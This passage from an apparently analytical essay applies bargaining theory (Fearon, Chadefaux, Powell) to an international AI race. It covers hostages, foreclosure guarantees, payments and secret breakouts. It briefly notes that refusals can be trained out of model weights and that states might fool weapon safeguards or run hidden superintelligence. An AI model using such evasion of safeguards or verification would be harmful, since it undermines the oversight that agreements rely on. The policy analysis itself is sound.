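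The host countries are another uncertainty. Friedman objected that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient land rather than sovereign states, and warned that someone might be tempted to seize the valuable, exposed data centres. A Mongolian government might also demand something in return for giving either side access to the machines.

Hostages also protect only the countries that hold them. A reader commenting on a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan argued that any plan to spread power widely has a nearly identical alternative that leaves power with the people carrying it out, and that those people would rationally choose the alternative. The United States and China could keep every promise to each other while cutting the share of benefits that goes to smaller countries and their own citizens. A smaller country with a vital part of the chip supply chain could object effectively,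 but most have nothing comparable to withhold.

### Giving up the power to renege

The surest remedy is to make breaking the promise impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems without the abilities that could give it dominance, or systems that refused to help attack other countries even on government orders. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, also proposes such systems as a strong protection against a dominant state. A similar guarantee for payments might require AI systems to keep serving the recipients whatever their owner ordered.

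If the guarantee were perfect, nobody would have to enforce anything after one side had won. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train its refusals away. Other countries would have to confirm that the United States had not done this, and that it had no secret system without the guarantee. The guarantee would also have to pass from each AI system to the successors it helped build. Patell and Guest warned that a method that could lock in an AI's principles for generations could just as easily lock in bad ones, and would make mistakes harder to correct.

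Even an AI system that refuses to design weapons might make discoveries in materials or biology that human engineers could turn into weapons. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this would also forbid much of the science that is supposed to be shared as payment.

Patell and Guest considered narrower guarantees for weapons. One is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Each side would have to trust the weapon to detect an attack, and would be tempted to look for ways to fool it. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Such limits would reassure a rival only if they covered most of the arsenal.

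States can also bargain directly over power. Fearon noted that a rising state may benefit from giving up some sources of its new strength, because this removes its rival's reason to attack. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) modeled states that negotiate over both territory and the military resources that decide wars. Chadefaux proved that these states never fight, however large or fast the coming shift in power, because the rising state can hand over enough resources now to make its later promises believable.

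This result favours mutual restraint over proposals in which one country races ahead and compensates the rest. Pausing at a held model prevents much of the shift in power, so when a payment falls due, each side can still punish the other roughly as well as before. In the example, if B's chance of winning a race stays at 50 percent, A can pay B 0.4 in every period. A has no reason to stop paying, because B would then race and each side would get 0.4, less than the 0.6 A keeps by paying.

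Chadefaux also studied why such bargains fail. Third parties, domestic politics and the difficulty of exchanging one kind of resource for another can make them not worthwhile. The main proof assumes that instruments of power have no other use, but AI chips do. A country that gives up chips to reassure a rival also gives up income, and may fall behind a third country that is not part of the agreement.

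Some of Chadefaux's historical examples are encouraging, such as the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, but another is a warning. On 30 July 1914, France pulled its troops back 10 kilometres along the German border to avoid appearing to threaten an attack, but Germany still declared war on France four days later.

### How certain the winner's dominance has to be

The argument so far assumes that A's dominance is certain. Patell and Guest replied that real governments would be much less sure. An adversary may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will be the country to get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten anyone's survival. Each doubt reduces how much assurance the adversary needs.

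Suppose an adversary will refrain from war if it sees no more than a 10 percent chance of being dominated by an aggressive United States, and it believes there is a 40 percent chance that a dominant United States would be aggressive. If it is certain that the United States will dominate, American assurances have to lower its estimate of that aggression from 40 percent to 10 percent. If it thinks dominance is only 50 percent likely, they have to lower the estimate only to 20 percent.

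B can reason the same way. Suppose B expects a share of 0.1 if A becomes dominant and 0.5 if it does not. If A offers the whole of today's unit, B will stay out of the race as long as B thinks the chance of A's dominance is below about 42 percent. If A offers only half, the limit is 28 percent. A's dominance might also be temporary, in which case its assurances have to last only until B catches up.

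Uncertainty can also raise the future share B needs to accept restraint, if B doubts A's dominance because it expects to win the race itself. If B expects a 60 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 5 to B, and the share it needs rises from 33 percent to 44 percent.

Experts disagree about how likely dominance is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance above 50 percent for a country that builds superintelligence alone. If B accepted that estimate, even the whole of today's unit would be too little. Fearon himself is more sceptical, arguing in a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that advanced AI will not end the mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons create. Patell and Guest likewise thought that a decisive advantage would require many demanding technical conditions.

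If Fearon is right, a winner would remain within reach of punishment. That gives its rivals good reason to worry less about their survival, but weaker reason to expect payment. A nuclear power can credibly threaten retaliation if someone tries to destroy it, but few would believe a threat of nuclear war over a missed payment. To collect what it was owed, the losing country would need smaller threats that it could carry out, such as closing a market or switching off chips on its territory.

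### Taking the payment and breaking out

The payer also has to worry that the recipient will break its promise. Suppose B takes all of today's unit, agrees to stand aside, and then races next period with its chances unchanged. This is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to B, more than racing at once. A gets 3.6, less than the 4 it would get from an immediate race. If A expects this, it will refuse to pay.

A secret breakout makes the problem worse because it improves B's odds. If B has an 80 percent chance of winning in secret, it will keep the agreement only if its share is at least 0.7. A can get 0.4 by racing openly, so the two would need a total of 1.1, which is more than there is to divide. A bargain is possible only if inspectors can hold B's chance of a successful secret breakout to 70 percent or less.

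The benefits A gives B can also improve B's odds. Fearon compared this to giving up strategic territory. In 1939, Stalin demanded some small Finnish islands that the Soviet Union wanted in order to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

Powell found that small concessions need not cause this kind of breakdown, because each side can adjust as the balance changes. The danger comes from a single concession that changes the balance sharply. For example, if fighting would destroy a fifth of the benefits, a breakdown is certain only when one concession raises the recipient's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. API access to a held model would probably raise it by much less, while the leader's weights and a large supply of chips might raise it by more.

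Late payment protects the payer, as the earlier calculations showed, but exposes the recipient to a winner that refuses to pay. Early payment protects the recipient but exposes the payer to a recipient that takes the money and then attempts a breakout. Both sides could leave deposits with a third party, so that neither had to go first. The third party would still have to know when someone had cheated, and a recipient whose breakout succeeded would be as hard to punish as any other winner, since losing its deposit would matter little to it.

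More efficient AI could eventually make breakouts undetectable. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A asked what would keep the agreement stable if researchers found a way to run superintelligence on modest hardware and both governments knew about it. Each could then run such systems in secret. Deposits and hostages would no longer help, since nobody would know when to claim them. The two governments might still hold back if each believed that its own superintelligence would be too dangerous to switch on.
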